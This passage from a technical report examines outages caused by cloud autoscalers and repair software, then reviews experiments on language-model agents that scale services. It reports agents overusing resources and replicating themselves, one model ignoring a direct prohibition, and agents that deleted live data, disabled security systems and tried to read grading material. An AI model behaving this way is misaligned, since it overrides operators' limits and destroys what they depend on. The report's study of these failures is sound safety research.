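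### 7 December 2021: scaling that overloaded a network

Automated scaling can cause an outage even when it doesn't add too much capacity. The AWS outage of 7 December 2021, one of the largest in the incident survey, began, according to AWS (2021), with an automated activity to increase the capacity of one of its services. AWS does not name the service or suggest that the increase was larger than necessary.

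AWS runs most of its services and all of its customers' applications on a main network. A separate internal network holds basic functions such as monitoring, authorization and parts of the control plane for virtual machines. Specialized devices connect the two. At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time, the scaling activity caused many programs on the internal network to open connections at once, which overwhelmed those devices. Communication slowed, and programs responded by retrying, which kept the devices congested.

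These programs should have backed off, as they had in AWS's tests, but they contained a hidden fault that had caused no trouble in years of use. The scaling activity made them behave in a way AWS had not seen before.

The congestion also cut off the data engineers needed to find its cause. They worked from logs and first noticed errors in the internal name service, so they moved its traffic away from the crowded network paths. By 9:28 a.m. the name service was working again, but the congestion continued. Engineers then separated the largest sources of traffic, turned off some heavy services and added network capacity. Progress was slow because their tools for deploying changes also depended on the congested network, and because they did not want to disturb customers' applications that were still running. The network devices recovered fully at 2:22 p.m., almost seven hours after the congestion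 began.

Customers' existing virtual machines kept running throughout, but requests to start new ones did not work normally again until 2:40 p.m., so a customer whose service was short of capacity might have been unable to add any.

To prevent a repeat, AWS first switched off the scaling activity that had triggered the outage. It said it already had enough capacity and would not resume it until all the other repairs were in place. It also planned to fix the fault in the retrying programs within two weeks, and it changed the network settings to protect the devices from a similar surge. The network change is useful because it doesn't depend on every program backing off correctly.

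A year earlier, a "relatively small addition of capacity" triggered the failure of Kinesis, AWS's service for processing streams of data, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020). AWS distinguished this trigger from the root cause. A limit on how much capacity an autoscaler may add would not necessarily prevent such a failure, because even a small addition can expose a weakness elsewhere.

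### When scaling succeeds and the harm is the bill

In Buildkite's outages, excessive scaling caused a visible failure because one component had a fixed size. If every component can grow, customers may notice nothing and the company pays more. Jones (2019) argues in *Auto scaling changes performance bugs from an outage into a cost problem* that autoscaling makes expensive mistakes easier because it hides the symptoms.

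Suppose a programmer makes a change that doubles the computation needed for each request. On a fixed number of machines, responses slow down soon after the release, and in a bad case the service fails. Someone investigates and finds the change. A good autoscaler instead doubles the number of machines, so response times stay the same, but a service that used to cost $1,000 a day now costs $2,000.

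The bill may be the only sign that a system has scaled up too far. Jones says billing data is typically a day late, so the waste can continue for several days before anyone notices. Jones has made such mistakes more than once, at a cost of at least tens of thousands of dollars, but still considers autoscaling an improvement because extra cost is usually better than an outage. This argument is weaker for a small company that cannot pay the bill.

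In *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, Milkie Way's founder describes a test that the startup's team of seven engineers and trainees ran in March 2020. They were testing a program that collected information from web pages and stored it in a database on Firebase, Google's platform for building applications. The program ran on Cloud Run, a Google service that automatically starts more copies of a program, called instances, as requests arrive.

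Each instance read one page and sent Cloud Run a new request for each further page it found. This avoided a time limit that had interrupted the team's earlier version, but the code had no rule for when to stop. Pages that linked back to each other produced the same requests again and again. If every page led to ten more, three rounds would produce a thousand requests. Cloud Run kept adding instances to handle the requests, up to the default maximum of 1,000.

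The founder had set a budget of $7 and believed that Firebase was on a free plan. The test seemed to go well. The next day, the founder learned by email that Google had upgraded Firebase to a paid plan, that spending had exceeded the budget, and that the founder's card, with a $100 limit, had been declined. The bill was then about $5,000. It rose to $15,000 within five minutes and stopped at just under $72,000 two hours later.

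Most of the bill was for the database. The program read from it 116 billion times at $0.06 per 100,000 reads, which comes to $69,600. Everything else, including some 16,000 hours of running time on Cloud Run, cost less than $2,400. The limit of 1,000 instances held, but it did not cap the charges those instances could run up on another service. The founder estimates that a limit of two instances would have made the bill 500 times smaller, or about $144.

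The budget could not have prevented this. At its peak the program made about a billion reads a minute, fast enough to reach 116 billion in less than two hours. Billing data was at least 24 hours behind, according to the founder, so the money was spent before the first warning. The Firebase dashboard was also more than a day behind and still showed only 42,000 reads and writes for the month. Google's separate monitoring tool could have raised an alarm within three or four minutes, but it would not have stopped the spending.

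The declined card did not limit the debt either, and it led Google to suspend every project that used the same card, including the product Milkie Way was about to launch. Google later waived the charge.

These figures come from the founder alone, but the number of reads multiplied by the price accounts for nearly all of the bill. Google Cloud's *Best practices for cost-optimized Cloud Run services* also warns that delays in billing data can affect when a budget alert arrives, and it lists budget spend caps as a separate tool. Firebase App Hosting, which runs on Cloud Run, now has a default maximum of 100 instances, lower than the default Milkie Way encountered.

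Late alerts have continued to cause trouble. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a Google customer describes a sudden flood of automated requests to Google's Gemini AI models. The cause was apparently misuse of an access key, not autoscaling, but the customer's €80 budget alert arrived a few hours late. By the time the customer reacted, costs had reached about €28,000, and charges that had not yet appeared brought the total to over €54,000. A provisioning agent that relied on delayed billing data could overspend in the same way while the data still showed it within budget.

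### How far to trust a company's own account

Buildkite's reports are unusually detailed and include mistakes the company could have left out, such as the limits it had meant to lower. Other companies publish much less detail. The Pragmatic Engineer (2025), a software engineering newsletter, complained that the hosting company Heroku's long report on a 23-hour outage contained few specifics, and had to fill some of the gaps with likely explanations.

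Even a detailed outage report can appear to contradict itself. Buildkite lists "no latency impact" for its website and APIs during both periods on 9 September, but in its summary of the same outage it mentions higher latency and attributes the scaling to slow requests. The company may have measured latency in different places or averaged it over different periods, but outsiders don't have the data to check.

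Buildkite's two reports don't show how much each repair contributed. Buildkite added Redis capacity, paused releases and changed several scaling settings on the same evening. The system then stayed stable, but any one of these measures might have been enough. To find out, engineers would have to recreate the overload and try each measure separately. Neither report gives the cost of the extra pods and machines, so readers can't tell whether the runaway scaling was expensive.

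Runaways that only cost money are even harder to find in public reports. AWS promises a public summary only for problems with broad and significant effects on customers, such as the failure of a large share of control-plane requests. Waste in one customer's account becomes public only if the customer discloses it. Jones's losses are known because Jones mentioned them in a blog post, without dates or exact amounts.

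## Outages in which automatic repair made recovery harder

Buildkite's autoscalers added too much capacity. Repair software can do the opposite and remove or block capacity that still works, often while engineers are trying to restore a service. The best-documented case is the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 in the company's Northern Virginia region. It disrupted thousands of websites and applications, including Signal, Slack and Zoom, according to Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

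AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the outage from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day (all times Pacific). Automatic repair failed in three systems during those hours.

### The DNS software deleted the plan in use

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to store data. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a load balancer. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and their capacity often changes, so AWS uses software to keep the DNS records up to date.

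One component, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and writes plans that set how much traffic each should receive. Another, the Enactor, applies the plans through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor do the same work in separate availability zones, which are groups of data centres that should not fail together, so updates can continue if one zone fails.

Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. It then updates DynamoDB's DNS names one by one, taking a lock for each so that two Enactors can't change the same records at the same time. If another Enactor holds the lock, the first one waits and tries again.

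Craig Howard, an AWS engineer who works on DynamoDB, later explained the failure at the company's annual conference. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatic transcript of the talk. With Howard's invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. One Enactor started on plan 110 but failed to get a lock several times in a row, which was very unusual. While it waited between attempts, the Planner produced many newer plans.
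2. Another Enactor installed plan 145 and began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor got the lock and installed plan 110 over the newer one. Its check of the plan's age had been correct at the time but was now out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted plan 110, and with it every address under DynamoDB's main name in the region.

Anyone who looked up the name now got an empty answer. The Enactors were still running, and the next plan should have put the addresses back. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that engineers could quickly undo a bad change. Route 53 had to accept the new addresses and the pointer together or reject both. Every update failed because the plan in use no longer existed and the code could not handle a pointer to nothing. Howard said that without this problem, the outage would have been very large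 but short.

Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the failure, all meant to improve reliability: multiple Enactors, locks, clean-up, all-or-nothing updates and the ability to undo a change. After the outage, AWS built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct. Small changes over the years had introduced the fault, so a rigorous check before launch would not have found it.

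By 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes into the outage, engineers had identified the DNS records as the cause. One alarm had pointed directly to the problem, but sorting through the hundreds of others took 15 minutes. The engineers had practised for DNS updates stopping, but many of their recovery tools worked through the Enactor, which had broken. They got some internal tools working again by 1:15 and restored the records by 2:25. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty DNS answer expired.

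AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every other region by 5:38 a.m., because the same failure could have happened there. The existing DNS records kept working. DynamoDB could not easily add capacity while they were off, but AWS forecasts its needs weeks or months ahead and avoids emergency additions. By 28 October, AWS had installed a fix everywhere and turned the software back on.

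### EC2 could not finish its own repairs

The next failure was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 uses a system called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) to track its physical servers. DWFM holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that it renews by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the DynamoDB failure. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease.

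When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., DWFM tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before DWFM could complete them. It then queued more attempts and made no progress. This was a metastable failure because the repair work kept DWFM overloaded even after DynamoDB had recovered.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so engineers tried several measures, taking care not to cause further trouble. It took them almost two hours to get to the repair that worked. At 4:14 a.m. they throttled incoming work and began restarting selected DWFM machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28, 74 minutes later, every server in the region had a lease again.

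Many new virtual machines still didn't work properly because Network Manager, the system that sends each machine its network settings, had a large backlog. From 6:21 a.m. the delays grew, so machines could start without a network connection. Engineers reduced the load on Network Manager, and the delays were back to normal by 10:36. They began to relax the throttling at 11:23, and EC2 was working normally by 1:50 p.m.

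The error messages during these hours could easily have misled a provisioning agent. EC2 rejected many requests with "insufficient capacity", although the physical servers were there and only lacked leases. An agent that took this error literally might have tried one machine type after another, adding requests to a control plane whose load engineers were trying to reduce. The other common error, "request limit exceeded", came from the throttling, and the helpful response was to wait.

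### Health checks removed working load balancers

The network delays also affected AWS's Network Load Balancer (NLB) service, which spreads traffic across customers' machines. A separate subsystem tests the load balancers and the machines behind them, and removes unhealthy ones from DNS. That morning, the subsystem put new EC2 machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some tests failed even though the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy. These tests could pass when repeated, so the subsystem kept removing working components from DNS and putting them back.

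The constant changes added to the subsystem's load and slowed its tests. The delays then triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire availability zone. Failover is useful if the zone has failed. But if a customer has spread its capacity evenly over three zones, losing one leaves each of the others with 50% more traffic. Customers without enough spare capacity in the remaining zones saw more connection errors.

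AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back into service. AWS credits this step with ending the connection errors, which makes it one of the clearest cases of people stopping an incident by disabling the repair software. They turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., shortly after EC2 had recovered.

Repair software also took capacity from other AWS services:

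- **Lambda**, which runs customers' programs on demand, lost some of its internal machines from 7:04 a.m. because failed health checks triggered their termination. EC2 was still struggling to start new ones. Engineers slowed down less urgent work until Lambda had enough capacity again at 11:27.
- **Redshift**, a service for analysing data, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. The replacements could not start, which left some customers' clusters in a "modifying" state and unable to run queries. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m., but they did not restore the last of these clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the official end of the outage.

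AWS promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. It also planned to test DWFM's recovery process and to throttle work based on queue length. These were still plans when AWS published its summary, so they are not yet evidence that such controls work.

### Customers whose autoscalers kept relaunching machines

Some customers' autoscalers may have worsened the outage for them. The evidence is practitioners' testimony, without published logs or measurements. *Autoscaling Is Not Elasticity* (Jonathan, 2026) describes an incident with an Auto Scaling Group, the AWS tool that keeps a chosen number of virtual machines running. AWS's control plane was failing, so each new machine hung in the "pending" state and missed its health check. The group then terminated it and launched another, which also failed.

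Jonathan's team ended the loop by pinning the group, which means setting its minimum, maximum and desired size to the number of machines it already had. This took four minutes once they understood the problem, but they had to improvise because they had no written procedure. Jonathan doesn't date the incident. Another practitioner describes a very similar loop during the October 2025 outage, but the wording of the two accounts is so close that they may not be independent.

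A failed launch does not by itself harm running machines, but the loop becomes more dangerous if the autoscaler also terminates machines that have become slow, because it can't replace them. Lambda's loss of machines in October shows that this can happen even inside AWS. Repeated launches also add load to the control plane, though AWS doesn't say how much they added.

Several companies avoided the problem by stopping changes early. Instaclustr, which manages clusters for other companies, had disabled some operations by 2:33 a.m., including resizing by customers. Instaclustr's *Multiple systems affected by outage in AWS us-east-1* (2025) reports that it also stopped replacing machines and did not resume replacements or allow resizing until about 5:20 p.m., while its existing clusters kept running. Aptible's *Operation failures due to AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the hosting company blocked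 all new operations in the region so that none would stop halfway, and that applications on existing machines ran normally. These reports show that services can keep running during a freeze, but they don't show how the services would have fared without one.

A freeze is less useful when traffic is rising or machines are already failing. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Notification* (2025) warned customers that its firewall service might drop traffic because autoscaling could not add machines as their traffic grew. The billing company Chargebee (2025) could not start new machines either, and some of its application servers became unhealthy. It moved low-priority work elsewhere and restarted servers by hand. It also held back failed jobs until AWS's autoscaling had recovered, then ran them in stages to avoid overloading its systems, finishing on 22 October.

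### Google Cloud's restarting tasks overloaded a database

Google had a similar problem on 12 June 2025, when many programs restarted together. The failure was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's APIs is permitted and within its quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report.

On 29 May, Google added code to Service Control that crashed if certain policy fields were blank. Google released it one region at a time, but no policy used the new code, so the fault stayed hidden. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

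Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions began to recover, but in some larger ones, including us-central1 in Iowa, so many Service Control tasks restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read their policies from. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers had to limit how quickly new tasks could start and send some of the traffic to other databases.

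Google says the tasks lacked suitable "randomized exponential backoff". If 1,000 tasks fail together and each waits ten seconds, they will all retry at once, whereas if each retries at a random moment in the next 100 seconds, the database receives about ten requests a second. Google promised to check all its systems for suitable backoff.

The database overload did not start the outage, but it made recovery harder (Hochstein, 2025, *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*). Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, adds that a system's behaviour during recovery is very difficult to test because the system normally runs in a different state. Service Control's restart behaviour may have seemed adequate for years if only a few tasks ever restarted at a time.

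### Reddit's autoscaler terminated healthy servers

In an older case, Reddit's autoscaler destroyed working capacity because its information was incomplete. Reddit was down for over an hour on 11 August 2016, and its servers were not running normally until three hours after the outage began (The Register, 2016). Reddit engineer Neil Williams explained the cause in a talk the next year.

According to Williams in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, Reddit was moving to a new cluster of ZooKeeper, a system that stores shared records for a group of machines. A small program on each server registered that server in ZooKeeper, and the autoscaler read these records to decide which servers were healthy. Engineers planned to stop the autoscaler, point all the servers at the new cluster, then point the autoscaler there and restart it.

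Reddit's engineers had moved about a third of its servers to a new ZooKeeper cluster when a configuration tool called Puppet made its half-hourly run and restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old cluster, which had no records of the moved servers, so it treated them as unhealthy and terminated them.

The autoscaler replaced the lost machines, but some of them were cache servers, and their replacements started empty. Requests that the caches would normally have answered went to the databases and overwhelmed them. Engineers had to refill the caches gradually. When a lost machine held data, the repair is complete only once its replacement has that data too.

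The talk slides *Reddit's Architecture* (Williams, 2017) describe a new autoscaler that refuses to act on too many servers at once and checks whether the service on a machine is working, rather than just whether the machine has registered. Williams doesn't report an incident in which the new limit stopped a mass termination. Reddit could also have prevented this incident more simply, by putting an exit command at the top of the old autoscaler's script, which according to Williams would have made Puppet's restart harmless.

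An earlier Reddit outage in 2016 also involved self-healing software. During a major news event, engineers gave a very busy comment thread its own processing queue. Older comments were still waiting in the main queue, so some replies were processed before the comments they answered. The site detected the inconsistency, and every page view added another request to repair the thread. These requests filled the memory of the system that held all the site's queues, and voting, commenting and posting froze. Engineers had to restart the queue system, which lost the waiting messages. Reddit then limited the length of each queue.

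### Old information, simultaneous action and broken tools

Like the survey of metastable failures, these cases come from published outage reports, so they are more useful for showing how automatic repair goes wrong than how often it does more harm than good. Hochstein conjectures that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour from a subsystem meant to improve reliability, but could not tell whether the Google outage fitted this pattern.

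In several of these outages, the software acted on outdated information. The Enactor confirmed at every update that it still held the lock, but it checked the age of its plan only at the start. If it had compared plan ages within each update, it would have rejected plan 110. Provisioning agents can make the same mistake. An agent might list the idle machines in an account, spend ten minutes on other steps and then delete them all, including one that a colleague has since started using. To avoid this, it would need to check each machine again immediately before deleting it.

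Up-to-date information can also mislead, as in a Google Cloud (2026) outage in London on 20 October 2026. A cable fault cut the power supply to a data centre. Its second supply line was disconnected for repairs but still live on the far side of an open circuit breaker. The controller measured the voltage on that side, registered the building as powered and did not start the generators. It also blocked the staff's attempt to switch supplies remotely. The batteries ran out before the staff could finish moving the building to a standby supply, and the building had no power for almost an hour.

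When far more servers appear to have failed than expected, the information may be wrong. If each of a company's 1,000 servers has a 1% chance of failing in a given half-hour, the company should expect about ten failures. If its records show 330, a fault in the records or in something the servers share is much more likely than 330 separate breakdowns. Reddit's autoscaler handled each missing server separately and did not consider how many were missing in total.

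The overloads at EC2 and Google occurred because many renewals or restarts happened at once, though each was reasonable by itself. Extra copies of a program don't help if they all make the same mistake. The London data centre had a backup controller, but it ran the same logic and used the same sensors. The power failure then set off automatic failovers that overloaded neighbouring zones, and engineers later readmitted traffic to the restored zone gradually. Provisioning agents that are built on the same model and respond to the same alarm could all decide to add servers or replace the same machine.

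In London, Google's Bigtable database successfully moved properly configured customers to other zones, where it had enough spare capacity for them. BigQuery, a data-analysis service, had more trouble because an important part of it needed to scale up during the failover and couldn't. Google has since removed that dependence on autoscaling.

Repair tools can also depend on the system that has failed, as the DynamoDB engineers found with their Enactor. Google's public status system was down in June 2025, which delayed the first notice to customers by about an hour. The AWS outage disrupted the service that issues temporary credentials, and it disrupted sign-ins to the AWS website until 1:25 a.m. A customer might therefore have been unable to sign in to stop a runaway agent, which could have kept sending requests if it already had valid credentials.

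## Experiments on autoscalers with faulty signals and on agents that scale services

Experiments can compare how an autoscaler responds to misleading and accurate measurements, while an outage report can show only its response to the misleading ones. Park (2026), in *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, deliberately caused faults in virtual machines and calculated how much each fault would have distorted a scaling rule's decisions.

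### Faults that distort the measurements

Park ran a benchmark that imitates a social media site on six virtual machines at AWS. All six handled the same light traffic. Three also suffered a five-minute fault, and the other three showed what normal measurements looked like. There were four kinds of fault:

- a disk fault, in which the machine temporarily could not read or write its disk
- a router fault, in which incoming traffic arrived 200 milliseconds late
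- a software fault, in which half the data packets between the web server and its database went missing
- an attack that flooded the machine with traffic, in one version ("volumetric") with large numbers of web requests

Park then applied two scaling rules to 15 minutes of measurements. One was the Kubernetes formula for the number of replicas, using the highest reading in the period. The other changes the size of a machine instead of the number of machines, which engineers call vertical scaling. Park's formula for it simplifies to:

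recommended size = current size × (2 × highest use − target)

The largest errors came from this second rule with a target of 85%. On the c5a.2xlarge, a machine type with eight virtual processors, disk faults and volumetric attacks each increased the recommended size by more than 140%, and the software fault increased it by 69.1%. Router faults reduced it by 16.7%.

The direction of the error depended on how the fault affected processor use. After a disk fault, the machine worked through a backlog of reads and writes, and processor use approached 100%. During a router fault, programs waited for the network, so processor use fell while responses to users slowed. In that case, an autoscaler that watched only processor use would have removed capacity from a service that was already slow.

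Part of the 140% arises because the size formula counts the highest reading twice. Suppose a machine normally peaks at 66% and a fault pushes the peak to 100%. The recommendation then rises from 0.47 to 1.15 times the current size, an increase of about 145%. With the same two readings, the replica formula would raise the recommendation by only about 52% before rounding. Park's errors for replicas were smaller, at most 66.7% with the 85% target. The size formula would also shrink a machine that was exactly on target by 15%, so the 140% may not apply to autoscalers that use a different rule.

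Extra replicas were still a more expensive mistake than oversized machines, because each replica is a whole machine. Disk faults raised the cost of the recommended replicas by as much as $258 a month, compared with about $44 for the recommended machine size. An extra eight-processor machine costs roughly $258 a month, so a five-minute fault would add that much only if the autoscaler kept the machine long after the fault ended.

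No live autoscaler acted in this experiment. Park assumed that any change would take effect immediately and did not observe what happened next, so the results cannot show a feedback loop like the ones at Buildkite. Park also chose the attack settings partly because they tended to mislead the scaling rule, so the figures show how wrong a rule can be under bad conditions but not how often it is wrong.

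Park suggests checking several measurements together, such as disk activity and processor use. A provisioning agent could do this without a special rule, because it can read logs and look for the cause of a slowdown before it adds capacity.

### Agents that had to keep a service fast

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave language models much the same job as an autoscaler. Each agent ran as a service in a Kubernetes cluster and could use the command line to inspect and change the cluster. Its instructions were to watch the length of its request queue and its average response time, and to take "appropriate measures" to restore either one if it became unhealthy. The instructions did not mention replicas, set a maximum or give a price.

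The researchers then raised the reported response time from 50 to 150 milliseconds. The agent could read an operations manual and a record of its earlier commands and their results. Before each new command, it had to write down how it understood the situation, what it did not know, what it had learned and its next three steps. The researchers tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, and gave each of the resulting 21 versions ten trials.

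Zhang and colleagues treated three replicas as enough and defined the overuse rate as the share of trials in which the agent exceeded three. They also added up the replicas each agent created over its ten trials. Three is a reasonable choice because, in a trial they describe in detail, the service started with one replica and the Kubernetes formula gives 1 × 150 / 50 = 3. But nobody told the agents that three would be enough.

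The results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Trials in which it added replicas | Trials with overuse | Replicas added in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% | 66 |
| Qwen3-32b, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen3-32b, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0% | 0% | 0 |

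Claude Sonnet 4 added two replicas in every trial, for a total of 20, which was the number the task needed. Qwen-2.5-72b added 66 in total, 46 more than needed. Both models restored the service in every trial, so a test that measured only success would have given them the same score.

The overuse rate does not measure how far a model exceeded the limit. GPT-4o exceeded it in one trial out of ten, but in that trial it must have added at least 11 replicas to reach a total of 38. Qwen3-32b without reasoning exceeded the limit in every trial, but usually by only a few replicas. A low rate can also mean that the model could not do the task. Llama-3.3-70b never overused resources because it never managed to add a replica.

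Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. In this task, 14 of the 21 versions overused resources at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. Six of those seven belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the result is stronger evidence about some models than about language models in general.

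In one trial, an agent built on Qwen3-8b behaved much like a runaway autoscaler. It looked up the first service in the cluster's list and assumed that service was its own, but it was a decoy the researchers had put there. The agent scaled it to five replicas, saw no improvement and scaled it to ten. An autoscaler makes the same mistake when it adds pods but the real problem is a slow database. The agent had tools to find out why the extra replicas weren't helping, but it didn't use them.

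### The effects of reasoning and of a prohibition

Reasoning seemed to reduce overuse. With it, the overuse rate fell from 70% to 50% for Qwen3-8b and from 100% to 80% for Qwen3-32b. Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen3-8b's written reasoning to see why. In one trial, the service was still unhealthy after the model had gone from one replica to two. Its reasoning mentioned that the new replica might not be ready yet or that the measurements might be out of date, and it chose to check before adding more. Without reasoning, the same model would go straight to five replicas.

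Kubernetes handles this problem by counting unready pods as 0% busy. An autoscaler can handle it only if a programmer foresaw it, whereas the model inferred it from the situation. But the evidence that reasoning helps in general is weak. Each of the two improvements was a difference of two trials out of ten, which could easily be chance. QwQ-32b, which always reasons, overused resources in every trial, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did, with or without extended reasoning.

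The researchers also repeated the task with a sentence that forbade the agent to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. They tried this on four models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding replicas altogether.
- o4-mini added replicas in 20% of trials instead of 90%, and its overuse rate fell from 60% to zero.
- Qwen3-32b without reasoning still added replicas in 90% of trials and overused resources in 70%.
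- Claude Sonnet 4 behaved exactly as before and added two replicas in every trial.

Of the Claude models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied perfectly in Zhang and colleagues' table, although their text says they all did. Claude Sonnet 4 had no overuse in the original task and seemed the safest of the capable models, but it then ignored a direct prohibition ten times out of ten. A model can evidently judge how much capacity a service needs and still disobey a limit on it.

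The instruction also put the agents in a difficult position, because they still had to restore the service and adding replicas was the obvious way to do so. The prompt let them reply only with another command or a statement that they had finished, so they could not properly report that the task was impossible or ask for permission. In one trial o4-mini kept checking the service's status without acting. The researchers class this as a failure, "behavioral paralysis", but an operator who meant the prohibition seriously would probably have preferred it to an agent that disobeyed.

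An instruction in a prompt is therefore an unreliable limit. If the operator had set a quota of three replicas in Kubernetes, the cluster would have rejected a fourth regardless of which model requested it.

### Self-replication or poor capacity planning

Autoscalers routinely add replicas to overloaded services. In this experiment, adding replicas counts as self-replication because the service was the agent itself. For open models, each new replica included a full copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the agent used a model such as Claude or GPT-4o, the replica contained only the agent's software and settings and called the same model at the provider.

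Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the agents would add just as many surplus replicas to an online shop, given the same measurements and tools. If they did so, poor judgement about capacity would be a simpler explanation than an attempt to copy themselves.

The details they do give mostly point to poor judgement. The agents had no information about cost, and their instructions gave them no reason to stop at three. Human engineers also commonly run one or two extra replicas as a precaution. The agent that scaled the decoy gained no copies of itself.

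Zhang and colleagues also tested a setting in which an outside process kept shutting down the service's replicas. Several models that had been restrained in the first task then created far more replicas than they needed. The instructions again told the agents to keep the service available, so they may have done this for their users rather than to preserve themselves.

The researchers make a good case for counting surplus replicas whatever the agent's motive, because extra replicas compete for space in the cluster, use the network and make the system harder to monitor. They also note that many individual developers give agents full control of a cluster without the access controls a large company would have. These are good reasons to measure overuse, but a fourth replica isn't evidence that the agent was trying to spread.

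It helps to distinguish an agent's ability to obtain capacity from its tendency to take too much, and both from any resulting harm. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) measures ability. According to Zhang and colleagues, it divides autonomous replication into obtaining resources, copying out model weights, deploying onto computers and staying in operation. Its tests of obtaining resources and deploying onto computers are the closest to provisioning. A high score would mean that an agent can obtain computing power, but not that it would do so unasked. An agent that obtains a machine also may not be permitted to use it for its task. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats that permission as a question of access control.

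Zhang and colleagues add a measure of tendency, since their agents decided for themselves how much to scale, but they did not measure harm. The experiments took place in an isolated cluster, and the risk score, calculated from success, overuse and replica counts, leaves out cost, which could differ widely between models. They gave each instance of an open model four high-end graphics processors (GPUs), while an instance that called an outside model needed none. If every replica of Qwen-2.5-72b received the same allocation, its average surplus of 4.6 replicas would tie up about 18 GPUs, while four or five surplus copies of a small program that calls Claude might cost very little.

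The experiment also ended too early to show how long surplus replicas would keep running. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as adding replicas during a surge and removing them afterwards, but according to the agent's prompt, the task was complete once the service was healthy. An agent that left ten replicas running for a month would have scored the same as one that removed them an hour later.

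### Newer models and unfinished work

The models in these trials date from 2025 or earlier. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for other risks, but their chapter on self-replication still covers the 21 older models. No known study repeats the scaling task with 2026 models, so the overuse rates above may be well out of date.

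Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test, *InfraBench*, that includes models from 2026. They gave agents full administrator rights on real and virtual machines and asked them to carry out 12 tasks, such as removing a crashed node from a database cluster or setting up a storage system. None of the tasks involved autoscaling. They tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts at each task.

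The best combination, Anthropic's Fable 5 with Claude Code, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. Across all combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last and only 38.9% of those on cleaning up. Gao and colleagues explain that agents often stopped at the first visible sign of success. This habit is worrying in an agent that is supposed to delete rented machines after use.

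The cleanup figure, however, comes from two tasks, neither of which involved deleting rented machines. In one, the agents had to close an incident record after restoring a data service, and they did so in one of 54 checks. In the other, they had to remove leftover software and correct some scheduler limits. The agents also did not see the grading criteria, so some failures may reflect unstated expectations.

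A few agents took destructive shortcuts. One deleted a database node's live data to make the node rejoin its cluster. Another turned off a security system on seven machines because one security profile was blocking it. An automated review flagged only 27 of 16,511 commands, mostly for attempts to find or read the grading material, but its records of the commands it classified as safe were incomplete, so the true number could be higher.

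Agents can also run up costs without creating any machines. One attempt at the data-service task took 1,630 steps and used about 60 million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The whole test cost an estimated $0.82 to $193.93, depending on the combination, and the most expensive combinations were not the most reliable. A server limit would not stop an agent that keeps failing at the same task, so the operator also needs a limit on steps or tokens.

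### Language models as autoscalers

A language model can do well as an autoscaler if engineers design the system around it. In *ORACL*, Bai, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to diagnose slow services and decide how much capacity each one needs. They gave it much more help than Zhang and colleagues gave their general-purpose agents.

Because language models are poor at comparing numbers such as 80% and 85%, other software turns the measurements into labels such as "low" or "high". A separate program forecasts the traffic. The model also receives a description of how the services depend on each other and how long each takes to start. The model lists possible faults, assesses whether more resources would fix them and recommends a change. A simple set of rules rejects obviously unsafe changes before they reach the cluster.

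Bai and colleagues compared ORACL with three other autoscalers on a five-machine cluster. On a small online shop, with one day of training data for each system that needed it, ORACL had the lowest average response time, at 162 milliseconds after a warm-up period. A standard threshold autoscaler took 269 milliseconds, and the other two learning systems took 206 and 234. On a larger train-booking application, with the competing systems fully trained, the other two learning systems were slightly faster on average. ORACL's response time was about 10% longer than the faster one's and about 65% shorter than the threshold autoscaler's.

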